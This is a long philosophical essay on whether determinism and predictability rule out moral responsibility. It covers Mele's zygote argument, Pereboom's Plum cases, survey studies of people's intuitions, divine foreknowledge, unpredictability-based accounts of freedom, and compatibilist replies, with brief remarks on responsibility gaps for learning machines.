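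The point about zygotes is correct, and it explains why conception alone does not determine Ernie's later acts. But it does not refute premise 2, which compares Ernie with a man whom nobody controls and does not require that Diana could succeed in every deterministic universe. A defender can also use Todd's version, in which Diana chooses all the initial conditions and so can pick surroundings, as well as a zygote, that suit her purpose.

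### Determinism or the lack of self-creation

Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, objects that the argument's two premises do not entail its conclusion that determinism rules out responsibility. Even if true, the premises show at most that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible, not that determinism is the reason. Similarly, nobody with flu can run a mile in one minute, but flu is not the reason.

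Mickelson suggests that Ernie may lack responsibility because he did not create himself. Strawson's Basic Argument makes self-creation a condition of responsibility, and one that is impossible to meet. Bernie did not create himself either, and neither does anyone in a universe with chance. Determinism would then matter only in making it easy to trace the lie back to a zygote over which Ernie had no control.

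Mele had already weakened his conclusion in 2013, to the claim that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic universe is morally responsible for anything. Mickelson accepts that the revised argument is valid. Anyone who believes they live in such a universe will find the weaker conclusion just as disturbing, but her objection still matters for what could restore responsibility. If determinism is what rules out responsibility, chance in the right place might restore it, as Robert Kane hopes, but nothing will if the reason is that people don't create themselves. A defender who blames determinism in particular has to show that it best explains why Ernie is not responsible.

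### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom offers an explanation of this kind in his four-case argument. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill a person called White for selfish reasons, and his decision meets the usual compatibilist conditions.

1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to reason about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, which they know will lead him to kill White.
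2. Neuroscientists program Plum early on, so that years later he will reason selfishly and kill White.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish society that trains him to reason in the same way, and he kills White.
4. Plum grows up normally in a deterministic universe, comes to reason in the same way, and kills White.

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility, so if Plum is not responsible in case 1, he is not responsible in case 4 either. According to Pereboom, the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that in every case his act results from a deterministic process that began with causes beyond his control.

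Michael McKenna starts from case 4 and works back to case 1. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in case 4, and so should be undecided. If none of the steps between the cases affects responsibility, that person should also be undecided about case 1. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report that philosophers who give this reply often cite real-life examples, such as new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control. Harry Frankfurt goes further than McKenna. He holds that responsibility depends on the structure of a person's mind when he acts, and that someone whom manipulators have given a whole new character is responsible for what he does with it.

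A chain of small steps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because small differences can add up, as in the example of the first mammal. Some compatibilists also deny that the steps are as small as Pereboom thinks. De Marco and Cyr describe a proposal by the philosophers Montminy and Tinney that Plum is less to blame in case 1 because it is harder for him than for an ordinary person to do the right thing. He would hold back in only a small proportion of similar situations where he could kill someone for gain.

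Mele attacks Pereboom's explanation by adding chance to the cases. In his version, Plum might have passed out just before he decided, but did not. Nothing determined that he would kill White, yet he seems no more responsible than before. De Marco and Cyr give a stronger example, adapted from Mele, about a kind woman, Paru. While she sleeps, manipulators replace her values with those of a killer. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill the other or faint, and she kills one of them. She meets conditions that some libertarians consider sufficient for responsibility, but she does not seem responsible either.

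Examples like Paru's suggest that determinism is not the only thing that troubles people about manipulation, and that libertarians need a reply to these cases too. These examples are a weaker reply to the zygote argument because, as De Marco and Cyr note, it is hard to construct a similar case in which someone designed before birth meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems not to be responsible.

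### Foresight without design, and design without foresight

Diana foresees Ernie's lie and also designs him to tell it. The following variations separate her foresight from her design, and each keeps the zygote and its surroundings the same as in Mele's case.

| Variation | Does Diana foresee the lie? | Does she make Ernie? |
|---|---|---|
| Mele's case | yes | yes |
| She examines a naturally formed zygote, works out what will happen and leaves it alone | yes | no |
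| She assembles the zygote without working out what Ernie will do | no | yes |
| She plans the lie and later forgets whether she calculated correctly | only at first | yes |
| Lightning happens to assemble the zygote | no | no |

Ernie has the same thoughts and tells the same lie in all five cases. If Diana only examines the zygote, her calculation does not affect him, so it is hard to see how it could excuse him. Kearns uses a case like the one in which Diana makes Ernie without predicting his acts, and expects that only a committed incompatibilist would call Ernie unfree in it.

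De Marco and Cyr describe the published case closest to the lightning. An electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman called Natalie overnight, and she wakes up and kills her neighbour. If she is not responsible, a manipulator's intention cannot be the reason. But the storm destroyed Natalie's existing character, whereas the lightning gives Ernie the only character he has had. In that respect he is more like the Ernie whom Fischer's robot implanted.

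Foresight by itself therefore seems to make no difference to Ernie. It matters in Mele's case because it lets Diana turn her wish into a plan that cannot fail. Secrecy may matter as well. In another of Kearns's variations, Ernie discovers that Diana made him and carries out her plan because he is grateful to her. In another, he discovers the plan, rebels and lives a different life, which Diana did not foresee because of a small miscalculation. Ernie seems to act for himself in both variations, though both universes are deterministic. These are mostly philosophers' intuitions about the cases, and only surveys can establish how many people share them.

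Todd thinks Diana's foresight reveals that Ernie is unable to do otherwise. In his version, Diana wants Ernie to lie, but she also wants him to be torn between lying and telling the truth, and free to tell the truth. After 29 years and 364 days, Ernie is still torn and Diana is relaxed. Todd argues that if the choice were up to Ernie, she would be taking a risk and ought to be nervous. Her calm is a sign that he is unfree, but it does not make him unfree. If she forgot whether she had calculated correctly, she would become nervous, but he would be no freer.

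Todd accepts that a being who could see the future directly might know what a free person will do. It is also natural to say that a woman who always orders vanilla ice cream is free to order chocolate, even if her partner knows she won't. Todd sets this example aside because Ernie, unlike her, is torn. But compatibilists can ask why, if certainty based on her settled tastes can leave her free, certainty based on the causes of Ernie's choice cannot do the same for him. Diana may be calm because she knows that Ernie will not tell the truth, rather than because he is unable to. Todd's argument also does not affect compatibilists who follow Frankfurt and hold that Ernie can be responsible even if he had no alternative.

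### Blaming the maker

Foresight makes far more difference to Diana's responsibility than to Ernie's. Diana knew that Ernie's lie would cost his colleague her job, wanted that to happen, and made sure it did. If she had assembled the zygote without working out what would follow, she might have been reckless, but she would not have arranged the lie. If lightning had assembled the zygote, nobody would have arranged the lie.

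Mele describes the deterministic universe as Diana's own. If its laws also govern her, then earlier causes determined that she would make the zygote, so if determinism excuses Ernie, it excuses her too. An incompatibilist who wants to blame Diana instead of Ernie has to exempt her from those laws.

If a man hires a killer, both can be fully responsible for the death, and neither can offer the other's guilt as an excuse. Likewise, Diana's blame need not reduce Ernie's. De Marco and Cyr report the suggestion that people in Ernie's position seem innocent because we mistakenly assume it does. One way to test this suggestion is to remove the blameworthy maker. Mele does so by supposing that Diana is insane, and the case in which a storm changes Natalie does so more thoroughly. If the person still seems innocent, the explanation can't be that we blame a maker instead.

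A hired killer is not excused by his client's guilt, and Diana's guilt does not by itself excuse Ernie. But the client did not create the killer, so the comparison does not establish that Ernie and Diana are both fully responsible. If Fischer is right that a maker's intentions are irrelevant to the adult's responsibility, both can be fully responsible for the harm, Ernie for lying and Diana for arranging that he would. If premise 1 is true, Ernie is not responsible at all.

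In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Todd also argues that Diana has no standing to blame Ernie for the lie, and that the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. A simpler explanation is that Diana intended the lie herself. Someone who talks a friend into stealing cannot fairly reproach him for it afterwards, but the owner of the stolen goods can. Ernie's colleague may likewise still have standing to blame him, because she had no part in Diana's plan.

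### Makers who cannot predict

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry about machines that change their behaviour by learning. He argued that their makers and operators cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so lack the control that would make it fair to hold them responsible. He called this a *responsibility gap* and thought society must either live with it or give up such machines, though he considered giving them up unrealistic.

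But people can foresee a risk without being able to predict a particular act, as with the thousand insulted agents. The makers of a machine may likewise know roughly how often it will injure someone, even if they cannot say when.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, so no blame is missing. In other cases, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame because they allowed a machine to be more dangerous than it should have been. This is a good answer when the makers knew the risk or could have discovered it. With a new kind of machine, they may have had no reliable estimate of the risk, and whether they are to blame depends on how much testing they owed to other people before releasing it.

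## How people judge acts that were foreseen or fixed in advance

The zygote argument relies on the unproven judgement that Ernie is not responsible for his lie. Other arguments appeal to what people in general supposedly find obvious. Robert Kane wrote in 1999 that most ordinary people are "natural incompatibilists" until philosophers talk them out of it, while compatibilists such as Susan Wolf hold that common sense supports their view. Both are claims about what people think, so surveys can test them.

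In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) argue that incompatibilists need support from ordinary intuitions more than their opponents do. If the ordinary idea of responsibility doesn't require undetermined decisions, incompatibilists have to explain why anyone should add that condition.

### A robbery foreseen before the robber's birth

The same group had already surveyed Florida State University students who had not studied free will (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005, *Surveying Freedom*). The survey avoided the word "determinism" because many people in the group's earlier surveys took it to mean the opposite of free will. Instead, it described a supercomputer that deduces future events from all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer predicts that he will rob Fidelity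 Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. In other versions, Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. Each student read one version and answered one of the questions below.

| Share answering yes | Robs the bank | Saves the child | Goes jogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he act of his own free will? | 76% of 21 | 68% of 22 | 79% of 19 |
| Does he deserve moral blame or praise? | 83% of 18 | 88% of 18 | not asked |
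| Could he have chosen not to do it? | 67% of 21 | 38% of 21 | 43% of 14 |

The groups were very small. If 15 of 18 people blame Jeremy, the share in the wider population could plausibly be from about 60% to 95%. But two other stories gave similar results. In one, the universe restarts repeatedly from the same conditions, and Jill steals a necklace each time. 66% of participants said that she acted of her own free will, and 77% said that it would be fair to blame her. In the other, different families adopt identical twins, and genes and upbringing completely cause each twin's values. One twin keeps a lost wallet and the other returns one. Of about 35 students, 60% blamed the twin who kept the wallet and 64% praised the twin who returned one.

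Most students in one group thought Jeremy could not have chosen to leave the child in the fire, but most in another group praised him for the rescue. At least for good acts, these answers fit Frankfurt's view that a person can be responsible without having been able to act otherwise.

### An abstract question and a vivid crime

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, showed that people's answers depend heavily on how they are asked. They described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including decisions, so John's choice of French fries for lunch "had to happen". Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought B was more like our universe.

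Nichols and Knobe then asked some students, in the abstract, whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said he was fully morally responsible. When Nichols and Knobe shortened the story to one sentence and asked whether it was *possible* that Bill was fully responsible, 50% said yes.

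Nichols and Knobe thought the most plausible explanation was that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, but a horrible crime upsets them so much that they fail to apply it. To test this, they compared a man who rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes. Of the 44 students asked about Universe A, a clear majority of those who read about the rapist thought he could be fully responsible, while most of those who read about the tax cheat thought he could not. In Universe B, most students thought either man could be fully responsible.

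This does not show which answer deserves more trust. Nichols and Knobe also considered that people may normally use emotion to judge responsibility, in which case the vivid story would show how they really judge. They told another 19 people about the conflict and asked which answer to keep. Ten chose the abstract one and nine chose to hold Bill responsible.

Emotion cannot be the whole explanation, because most students also said that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will. Nahmias and Thompson report in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* that Knobe himself no longer thinks strong emotion causes the difference. They attribute it to the wording. Students who read that Universe B differs from A only in its "human decision making" may conclude that people in A do not really make decisions, or that they would do the same thing whatever they thought or wanted. Philosophers call this misunderstanding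 *bypassing*. Determinism does not imply bypassing, since Clara's hurry can still be one of the causes of her walking past the cyclist. Nahmias and Thompson report that most people who read the abstract question about Universe A misunderstood it in this way.

Knobe interprets the same answers differently. He thinks people see acting for a reason as incompatible with being caused to act. On his view, people who deny that reasons have any effect in Universe A have understood the story and are drawing a conclusion from determinism. The two explanations are hard to separate with a questionnaire because both predict that people who deny responsibility will also say the agent's wishes made no difference.

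The main cross-cultural study has the same problem. In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia the abstract question, and in each place a majority answered that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible. Nahmias and Thompson point out that between a quarter and a third of participants in every culture disagreed. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014), Sarkissian and colleagues preferred the abstract question because they had noticed that the surveys with compatibilist results tended to use specific and often upsetting crimes, which might bias the answers. The striking similarity between countries shows only that people there respond alike to this one question.

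### A scanner that predicts every choice

In *Free Will*, Sam Harris used an imaginary brain scanner to argue that free will is an illusion. He thought that if scientists could read a person's choices from her brain before she was aware of making them, she would see that her feeling of freedom was mistaken. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) used three experiments to test whether people agree. Perfect prediction did not lead most people to deny free will unless the scientists could also manipulate the person. Responses changed little when the story stressed that the mind is physical or replaced the scanner with mind readers.

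Nahmias and Thompson describe a closely related study with 122 students at Georgia State University. In the scenario, a woman called Jill wears a lightweight cap for a month, and neuroscientists use it to predict every decision she makes with 100% accuracy. On election day they foresee how she will vote before she is aware of having decided. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. Of the participants, 91% agreed that her vote for Governor was of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for it. Only 11.5% agreed that if the technology existed, people would not truly deserve blame for bad actions.

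A different group of 166 read that the neuroscientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When the neuroscientists did this, 80% said that she lacked free will and 74% said that she was not responsible. So participants' judgments of freedom depend on the story. In the first group, 80% thought that the scanner technology was possible, whereas most readers of the Jeremy story had thought the supercomputer impossible.

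### Whether participants accept the prediction

People who call Jill free may think that a choice can be free even if it was fixed in advance, or they may have tacitly assumed that hers was not fixed. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, argue for the second explanation. They compare it to an earlier experiment in which people heard a story about God answering two prayers and later remembered that he had finished one before starting the other, though the story gave no order. People had filled in the story with their usual assumptions about agents.

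Rose and colleagues gave the 2014 stories about Jill's vote to 102 people and kept the text on the screen while they answered. In the version with prediction alone, 94% said she chose freely. Of these people, 69% said she could still have voted for someone else after the predictive brain activity, and 84% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. In the version where scientists manipulated her, the figures were 12% and 21% among those who denied that she was free.

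People who gave these answers may still have accepted the prediction. "She could have voted for someone else" may only mean that she would have done so if she had wanted to, which is the conditional account of ability. In a simpler story about pressing a button with the left or right hand, 97% called the choice free, but only 24% of them said that Jill could have used the other hand after the brain activity occurred. That share was no higher than the 29% among people who said she was not free because scientists had manipulated her. Most people who called this choice free therefore did not claim that she could still depart from the prediction.

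In another of their experiments, 68 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone with *exactly* the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. The average was 5.23 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.12 when they controlled it. The conditional meaning of "could" does not explain the higher rating well, because a different wish would presumably show up as different brain activity.

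In the last experiment, 105 participants imagined that the universe restarted from the moment before Jill's decision, and estimated the chance that she would use her right hand instead of her left. When the scientists only predicted her choice, 69% gave a figure other than 0% or 100%. But 48% did so even when the scientists interfered with her choice, so some of these answers may express uncertainty about the story rather than a belief in undetermined choice.

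Rose and colleagues have good evidence that many participants do not take in the full implications of perfect prediction. Their evidence about determinism is less direct, because participants are told that the scientists are always right but not that Jill's brain leaves her only one possible choice. They acknowledge assuming that their findings extend to stories in which determinism is explicit.

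Comprehension checks do not remove the difficulty. For the story of the repeating universe, Nahmias and colleagues excluded students who denied that Jill makes the same decision every time. The remaining students remembered the story but may not have reasoned from it. The exclusions could also bias the results, because a student who thinks "Jill is free, so her decision can't be fixed" is reasoning as an incompatibilist but would fail the check. Nahmias and colleagues acknowledge that some of the students who failed their checks may have reasoned this way.

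Researchers still disagree about whether most people are natural incompatibilists. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* cites nine works as evidence that they are and seven as evidence that they are not. In May 2025, Sam Murray commented on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis had found that participants tend to answer questions about determinism inconsistently. If so, counting the answers may not reveal a settled opinion either way.

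### Surveys about the zygote

In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested the judgement on which the zygote argument depends. In his first main study, 532 people read one of several stories. In one, closely based on Mele's case, the goddess Diane makes a zygote, knowing for certain that it will become a man, Bill, who will kill his aunt on his thirtieth birthday to inherit her money. Bill does so after long deliberation. In a second version, Diane foresees the killing with only 95% probability, and in a third she has no part in Bill's conception. Other participants read similar stories in which Bill gives his inheritance to create a homeless shelter.

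Cova combined ratings of responsibility, blame or praise, and desert into a score from −3 to 3. When Diane made Bill and foresaw his act with certainty, 88% of participants gave scores above zero, counting the killing and the shelter together, so most did not share the judgement that he is not responsible. For the killing, the average score was 1.90 when Diane made him and was certain, 2.23 when she made him without being certain, and 2.73 when she had no part in his conception. The first two averages did not differ significantly, and Cova concludes that determinism was not what lowered the scores. The blame ratings alone are some evidence against this, because they were significantly lower when Diane was certain (1.74) than when she made him without being certain (2.28).

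A second study, with 1,111 people, separated Diane's design from her certainty more fully. In it, Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. Cova later added 255 people who read a version without a goddess.

| What Diane does | Average score if Bill keeps the wallet | Average score if he returns it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes Bill, certain of the act | 0.85 | 1.82 |
| Makes Bill, 67% sure of the act | 0.99 | 1.80 |
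| Leaves a natural zygote alone, certain of the act | 0.92 | 2.09 |
| Leaves a natural zygote alone, 67% sure of the act | 1.11 | 1.99 |
| Does not exist | 1.25 | 1.87 |

The differences among the four versions with Diane were not significant, and this time blame was no lower with certainty. So foresight without design had no detectable effect, as the earlier variations on Mele's case had suggested. But when Bill kept the wallet, the score was significantly lower if Diane had created him than if there was no goddess. Cova wonders whether the mere existence of a being who could have prevented the act makes people hold Bill less responsible.

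He explains the effect of design by what people think Bill is really like. Participants were less likely to say that the killing came from Bill's own desires and values when Diane had made him. Other research has found that people tend to think everyone is good deep down, which would explain why design mattered for the killing but not for the shelter. But the story says that Bill acted on his deeply held values when he killed his aunt. If participants doubted this, they too were changing the story, and their lower scores don't apply to Ernie as Mele described him.

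Most of Cova's participants held Bill responsible even though he had been designed before birth, whereas most readers of the scanner story excused Jill, an adult, once scientists had changed her decision. This difference counts against Pereboom's claim that the steps from a manipulated Plum to an ordinary one make no difference, at least as a description of how people judge.

### What a majority can settle

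Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements about complicated theoretical matters are significant. He would rather ask people who have thought long and hard about responsibility and remain undecided about compatibilism. Cova replies that moral responsibility is not a technical notion like those in physics, because people were praising and blaming each other long before there were philosophers. Both have a point, since training may help someone keep determinism in mind while judging Ernie but may also lead them to see the case as their theory requires.

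The surveys undermine the confident claim that nearly everyone starts out as an incompatibilist. They matter most for the zygote argument and Pereboom's four cases, which rely heavily on judgements about particular people. They matter less for the consequence argument, whose premises and rules of inference need to be checked separately. Someone can accept every premise and still not notice what follows, as the students who gave conflicting answers about Universe A may have done.

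It is also unclear what participants meant by responsibility. Some surveys included direct questions about desert, and Cova's participants mostly agreed that Bill deserved punishment for killing his aunt. But a person might agree because punishment deters other killers, and none of these questions separated desert-based from forward-looking responsibility.

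## Whether predictability rules out responsibility, leaves it alone or is needed for it

Most participants in the surveys held Jill responsible for a vote that scientists had foreseen, but excused her when the scientists changed her decision. They distinguished knowing what a person will do from making her do it. Suppose a forecaster in another city works out on Monday that Clara will walk past the cyclist on Tuesday, writes this down and tells nobody. If the forecaster burns the note, Clara still walks on, and for the same reason. The note is not a cause of her decision, so it cannot excuse her or make her more to blame. At most, it is evidence of something else that might excuse her, such as causes that settled her decision long before she made it.

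### Foreknowledge and causation

Theologians have argued for centuries about an extreme version of this case, because an all-knowing God would have foreseen every human act. Griffith (2017), in *Some Speculations about Semicompatibilism*, discusses Fischer's comparison of divine foreknowledge with determinism. Suppose God believed on Monday that Jane would go to the cinema on Tuesday, and God is never wrong. On Tuesday Jane can't change what God believed on Monday, so it seems she can't stay at home. The argument resembles the consequence argument, with God's belief in place of the remote past and the laws of nature.

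Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham reply that God's belief on Monday is partly a fact about what happens later. If an alarm clock rings at seven, nobody can change that later. But whether it rang two hours before Fischer started typing also depends on what he does at nine. Ockhamists think God's beliefs are like this second fact. Fischer answers that a belief is a definite state of mind, and that the same state would not have been a different belief if Jane had stayed at home. He concludes that foreknowledge threatens the ability to do otherwise as much as determinism does.

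Fischer thinks responsibility survives both foreknowledge and determinism, but that it is easier to defend in the case of foreknowledge, because God's belief does not bring about Jane's act. Someone who thinks determinism puts the source of an act outside the agent can therefore still accept that Jane is responsible for an act God foreknew. Fischer uses this to challenge incompatibilists. God's belief is entirely outside Jane and guarantees what she will do. If she can be responsible despite that, he asks, why should it matter that under determinism the condition that guarantees her act also causes it?

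In a related argument about the ability to do otherwise, Michael Bergmann noted that God believes Jane will go because she will go, whereas the earlier causes of her going did not happen because of her. Fischer replies that under determinism the causes may depend on Jane too, since they would have been different if she had stayed at home. But that dependence is too weak to remove the contrast. If a barometer had shown a lower reading, the air pressure would have been lower, yet the reading does not explain the pressure. Bergmann's difference is real and explains why foreknowledge does not threaten responsibility, but it leaves open whether causes excuse anyone, which is the question at issue in premise 4.

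Griffith suggests that determinism may be more worrying when someone with foresight set up the causes. A person who buys a ticket in a fair lottery can hope to win but can't rationally intend to, because she has no control over the result, whereas she can intend to win if she has rigged the lottery. A God who set up the causes of Jane's action, foreseeing what she would do, is in the same position as the person who rigged the lottery. Griffith is not sure that this would excuse Jane, and she notes that a causal chain involving some chance would also lead back to God. Her worry is about planning, as in Diana's case, so it does not apply to a forecaster who only watches.

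### Freedom as unpredictability

If the forecast changes nothing, predictability can matter only because of what it reveals about the agent. Some physicists and computer scientists think it reveals a lack of freedom. In a poll at a 2011 conference on the foundations of physics, 17 of 40 respondents thought a perfect predictor of their choices was possible, and 18 of 38 thought such a predictor would undermine free will. *The Free Will Function* (Hossenfelder, 2012) reports these figures and tries to define free will precisely enough to fit it into physics.

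She begins by requiring that a free agent be able to do something that nobody else could predict, even in principle. Unpredictability in practice is not enough, because the planets would then have had free will until Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of their motion. But she decides that unpredictability in principle is not enough either, because an agent's acts might be fixed by information that nobody could ever collect in full. She therefore requires that the act not follow inevitably from all the information available in principle beforehand, which rules out free will in any deterministic universe. She also excludes acts that result from chance, because radioactive material decays unpredictably and nobody thinks it is free.

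To show that something can satisfy both requirements, Hossenfelder invents a "free will function". An agent makes a series of decisions, each with ten options numbered 0 to 9. The function chooses by reading the digits of a number such as π backwards, starting very far along. Every choice has a definite value, so none is random. But if the digits are as varied as those of π appear to be, any finite run of choices occurs at many places in the number, with different digits next to it. So nobody could work out the next choice, even from a complete record of the agent's past.

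Hossenfelder does not suggest that people work like this, and if they did, the function would do little to make them responsible. Suppose that 7 means helping the cyclist and the function gives 3. It would have given 3 however badly the cyclist was hurt. She writes that one could loosely call the function the agent's character. But character matters to praise and blame because it includes caring about some things more than others, which a string of digits does not.

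She drops unpredictability as too weak and bases her final definition on determinism. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, focuses on prediction instead. He imagines a machine that forecasts all of Alice's choices and lets her check the forecasts afterwards. A "strong" compatibilist thinks that Alice could have free will even if this machine existed. A "weak" compatibilist thinks only that she could have free will in a universe governed by impersonal laws. Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one. He asks why, if an outsider could predict everything Alice did, we shouldn't admit that we fully understand how she works.

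Aaronson thinks the machine could rule out Alice's freedom even if it gave only the probabilities of her choices. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can state exactly how likely it is to decay in the next hour, so he does not count it as free. He thinks freedom requires *Knightian* unpredictability, the economists' term for cases where nobody can reliably assign probabilities. Brains might have this property because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly. If chaotic processes in the brain magnify the details of such states enough to affect some decisions, no machine could scan Alice well enough to predict her without killing her. Aaronson presents this as an open scientific question and is sceptical of the idea himself. It would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

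His proposal concerns the best predictions that physics allows anyone to make, so it avoids the objection that a person could lose her freedom because someone else got a faster computer. He grants that unpredictability is not the same as free will, but he tends to think free will requires it.

But some people seem to be predictable because they are free. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (Mandayam Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth, 2012) describes a patient who dreads a treatment but understands that he needs it. Like the saint who always follows her understanding, he is predictable if his will is strong. Aaronson could answer that even this man is not predictable in everything he does. But if he deserves credit for facing the treatment, it is hard to see why that should depend on whether a machine could also predict his other choices.

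### Agents who settle what happens

The philosopher Helen Steward holds that determinism would rule out responsibility because it would rule out agents. On her view, to act is to settle, at the moment of acting, what one's body will do. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled that Clara's legs would carry her past the cyclist, Clara would have nothing left to settle, and her walking on would not be an action.

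This argument does not depend on whether it would be fair to blame Clara, and it applies equally to animals. A bored cat may be unable to stop itself from stalking a mouse, but Steward thinks it can still vary its speed and route. In her view, people are morally responsible and cats are not, mainly because only people understand right and wrong.

Many philosophers hold that a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way, a view that allows for determinism. Steward objects that nobody has managed to say what the right way is. In an example from Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire caused the movement, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

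The difficulty is real, but it does not prove that actions must be undetermined. Steward also argues that, from infancy, people treat agents as the sources of their own movements. She accepts that this way of thinking could be confused, but thinks we should trust it until someone shows that it is. Compatibilists can also use "settle" in a weaker sense. In this sense, Clara's decision settles whether the cyclist gets her help, because he would have got it if she had decided to stop, even if earlier causes determined what she would decide.

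Steward's view rules out only forecasts that earlier causes guarantee to be right in every detail. A forecaster can still be certain that the cat will stalk the mouse, as long as some details of the cat's movements remain open until it acts.

### Two predictable thieves

Fischer and Mark Ravizza think responsibility depends on the process that actually leads to an act. They set two conditions on that process, and neither requires the agent to be unpredictable. First, the process must be responsive to reasons, which means it lets the agent recognise an understandable pattern of reasons, including moral ones, and act on at least some of them. Second, the process must be the agent's own, and she makes it her own by coming to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them.

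Suppose Ana and Ben each steal a bottle of wine from the same shop every Friday. A forecaster who has studied them both correctly predicts every theft. But they would behave differently if they had a better reason to leave the bottle.

| What happens on Friday | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | steals the wine | steals the wine |
| A police officer is watching | leaves it | steals the wine |
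| The shopkeeper says the thefts will cost an assistant her job | leaves it | steals the wine |
| A friend has just given them the same wine | leaves it | steals the wine |

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Ana is responsible for her thefts, but Ben is not, because he has a compulsion that no reason affects. If every Friday so far has been ordinary, the forecaster has predicted both equally well. A full model of each agent would show the difference, because it includes how the agent would respond to inputs that have never occurred. So a predictor who understood Ana and Ben well enough would know who was responsible as well as what each would do.

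Alfred Mele objected that Fischer and Ravizza's account requires too little responsiveness to reasons. He described a man whose fear of going out is so severe that he would not attend his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave if his house were on fire. The man recognises reasons and would act on at least one of them, but few people would blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could require more responsiveness, but then they would have to say how much is enough.

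Incompatibilists have a more basic objection. In a deterministic world, earlier causes determine that Ana will steal on an ordinary Friday. Although the table shows that she has a capacity that Ben lacks, it doesn't show that she deserves to suffer for failing to use it when the causes of her failure were already in place.

### Resentment and the detached stance

P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, argued in 1962 that such disputes overlook what people are doing when they hold each other responsible. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts the same whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent it far more if it was contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. P. F. Strawson thought that regarding someone as responsible is largely a matter of being ready to feel these things towards him.

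People stop resenting the man if they learn that he tripped, because he showed no ill will. They also stop if he is a small child or severely deranged, because he is not capable of ordinary adult relationships. Neither excuse is a claim that his act had causes. Determinism, if it is true, applies to everyone, so it cannot be what distinguishes the child from the adult.

People who take a detached stance towards the deranged man see him as someone to manage, treat or train. P. F. Strawson called this the *objective attitude*. People can take it towards ordinary adults too, for example to escape the strain of a relationship. Anyone whose job is to forecast how others will behave may easily slip into it. But P. F. Strawson thought that human beings could not live like this all the time, and that a theory about causes would not give them a good reason to try. Being able to predict what someone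 will do also doesn't by itself make a person detached. A woman may be sure that her brother will forget her birthday again and still resent it when he does.

The weakness of P. F. Strawson's argument is that people might be unable to stop resenting each other even if their resentment were unfair. They also sometimes resent a cruel person less when they learn how he became cruel, as with JoJo, the dictator's son. An incompatibilist can argue that all our excuses rest on the idea that it is wrong to blame people for what they could not help, and that determinism extends this excuse to everyone. Strawson's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a successful forecast must end resentment, but a weaker reply to Galen Strawson, who grants that the feelings are nearly impossible to give up but denies that this justifies them.

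### Who or what causes the act

Predictability would also leave responsibility alone if the person still caused the predicted act. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, defend this idea with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, a conscious mind corresponds to a set of parts, such as neurons, that have more power to affect one another as a whole than they would have separately. Tononi and colleagues argue that only a conscious whole exists in its own right, and that only what exists in its own right can truly cause anything. On their view, when Clara considers her options, weighs her reasons and walks on, she causes the act rather than her neurons, and she is responsible for it. They add that the more broadly people understand the context of a decision, the more free will they can exercise.

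Tononi and colleagues also deny that a computer simulating a brain would exist or cause anything in this sense. If they are right, the computer in the safe could predict the cook's omelette without containing anyone who chose it. Krumm and Müller's idea of computational sourcehood suggests instead that the computer contains a second instance of the cook. But the argument is only as strong as their theory, which more than a hundred researchers called pseudoscience in a 2023 open letter. And the Basic Argument would still apply even if Clara were the true cause of her act, because she did not choose to be the kind of person who would cause it.

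List reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of consciousness. In his paper on AI systems, he proposes three conditions for free will. The agent must act on goals and beliefs, it must have alternatives at the level of agents, and its intentions must make the difference to what it does. He rejects unpredictability as a further condition. He applies the same test to machines and to people, since a person also consists of cells that have no minds of their own. He leaves open whether any current AI system passes.

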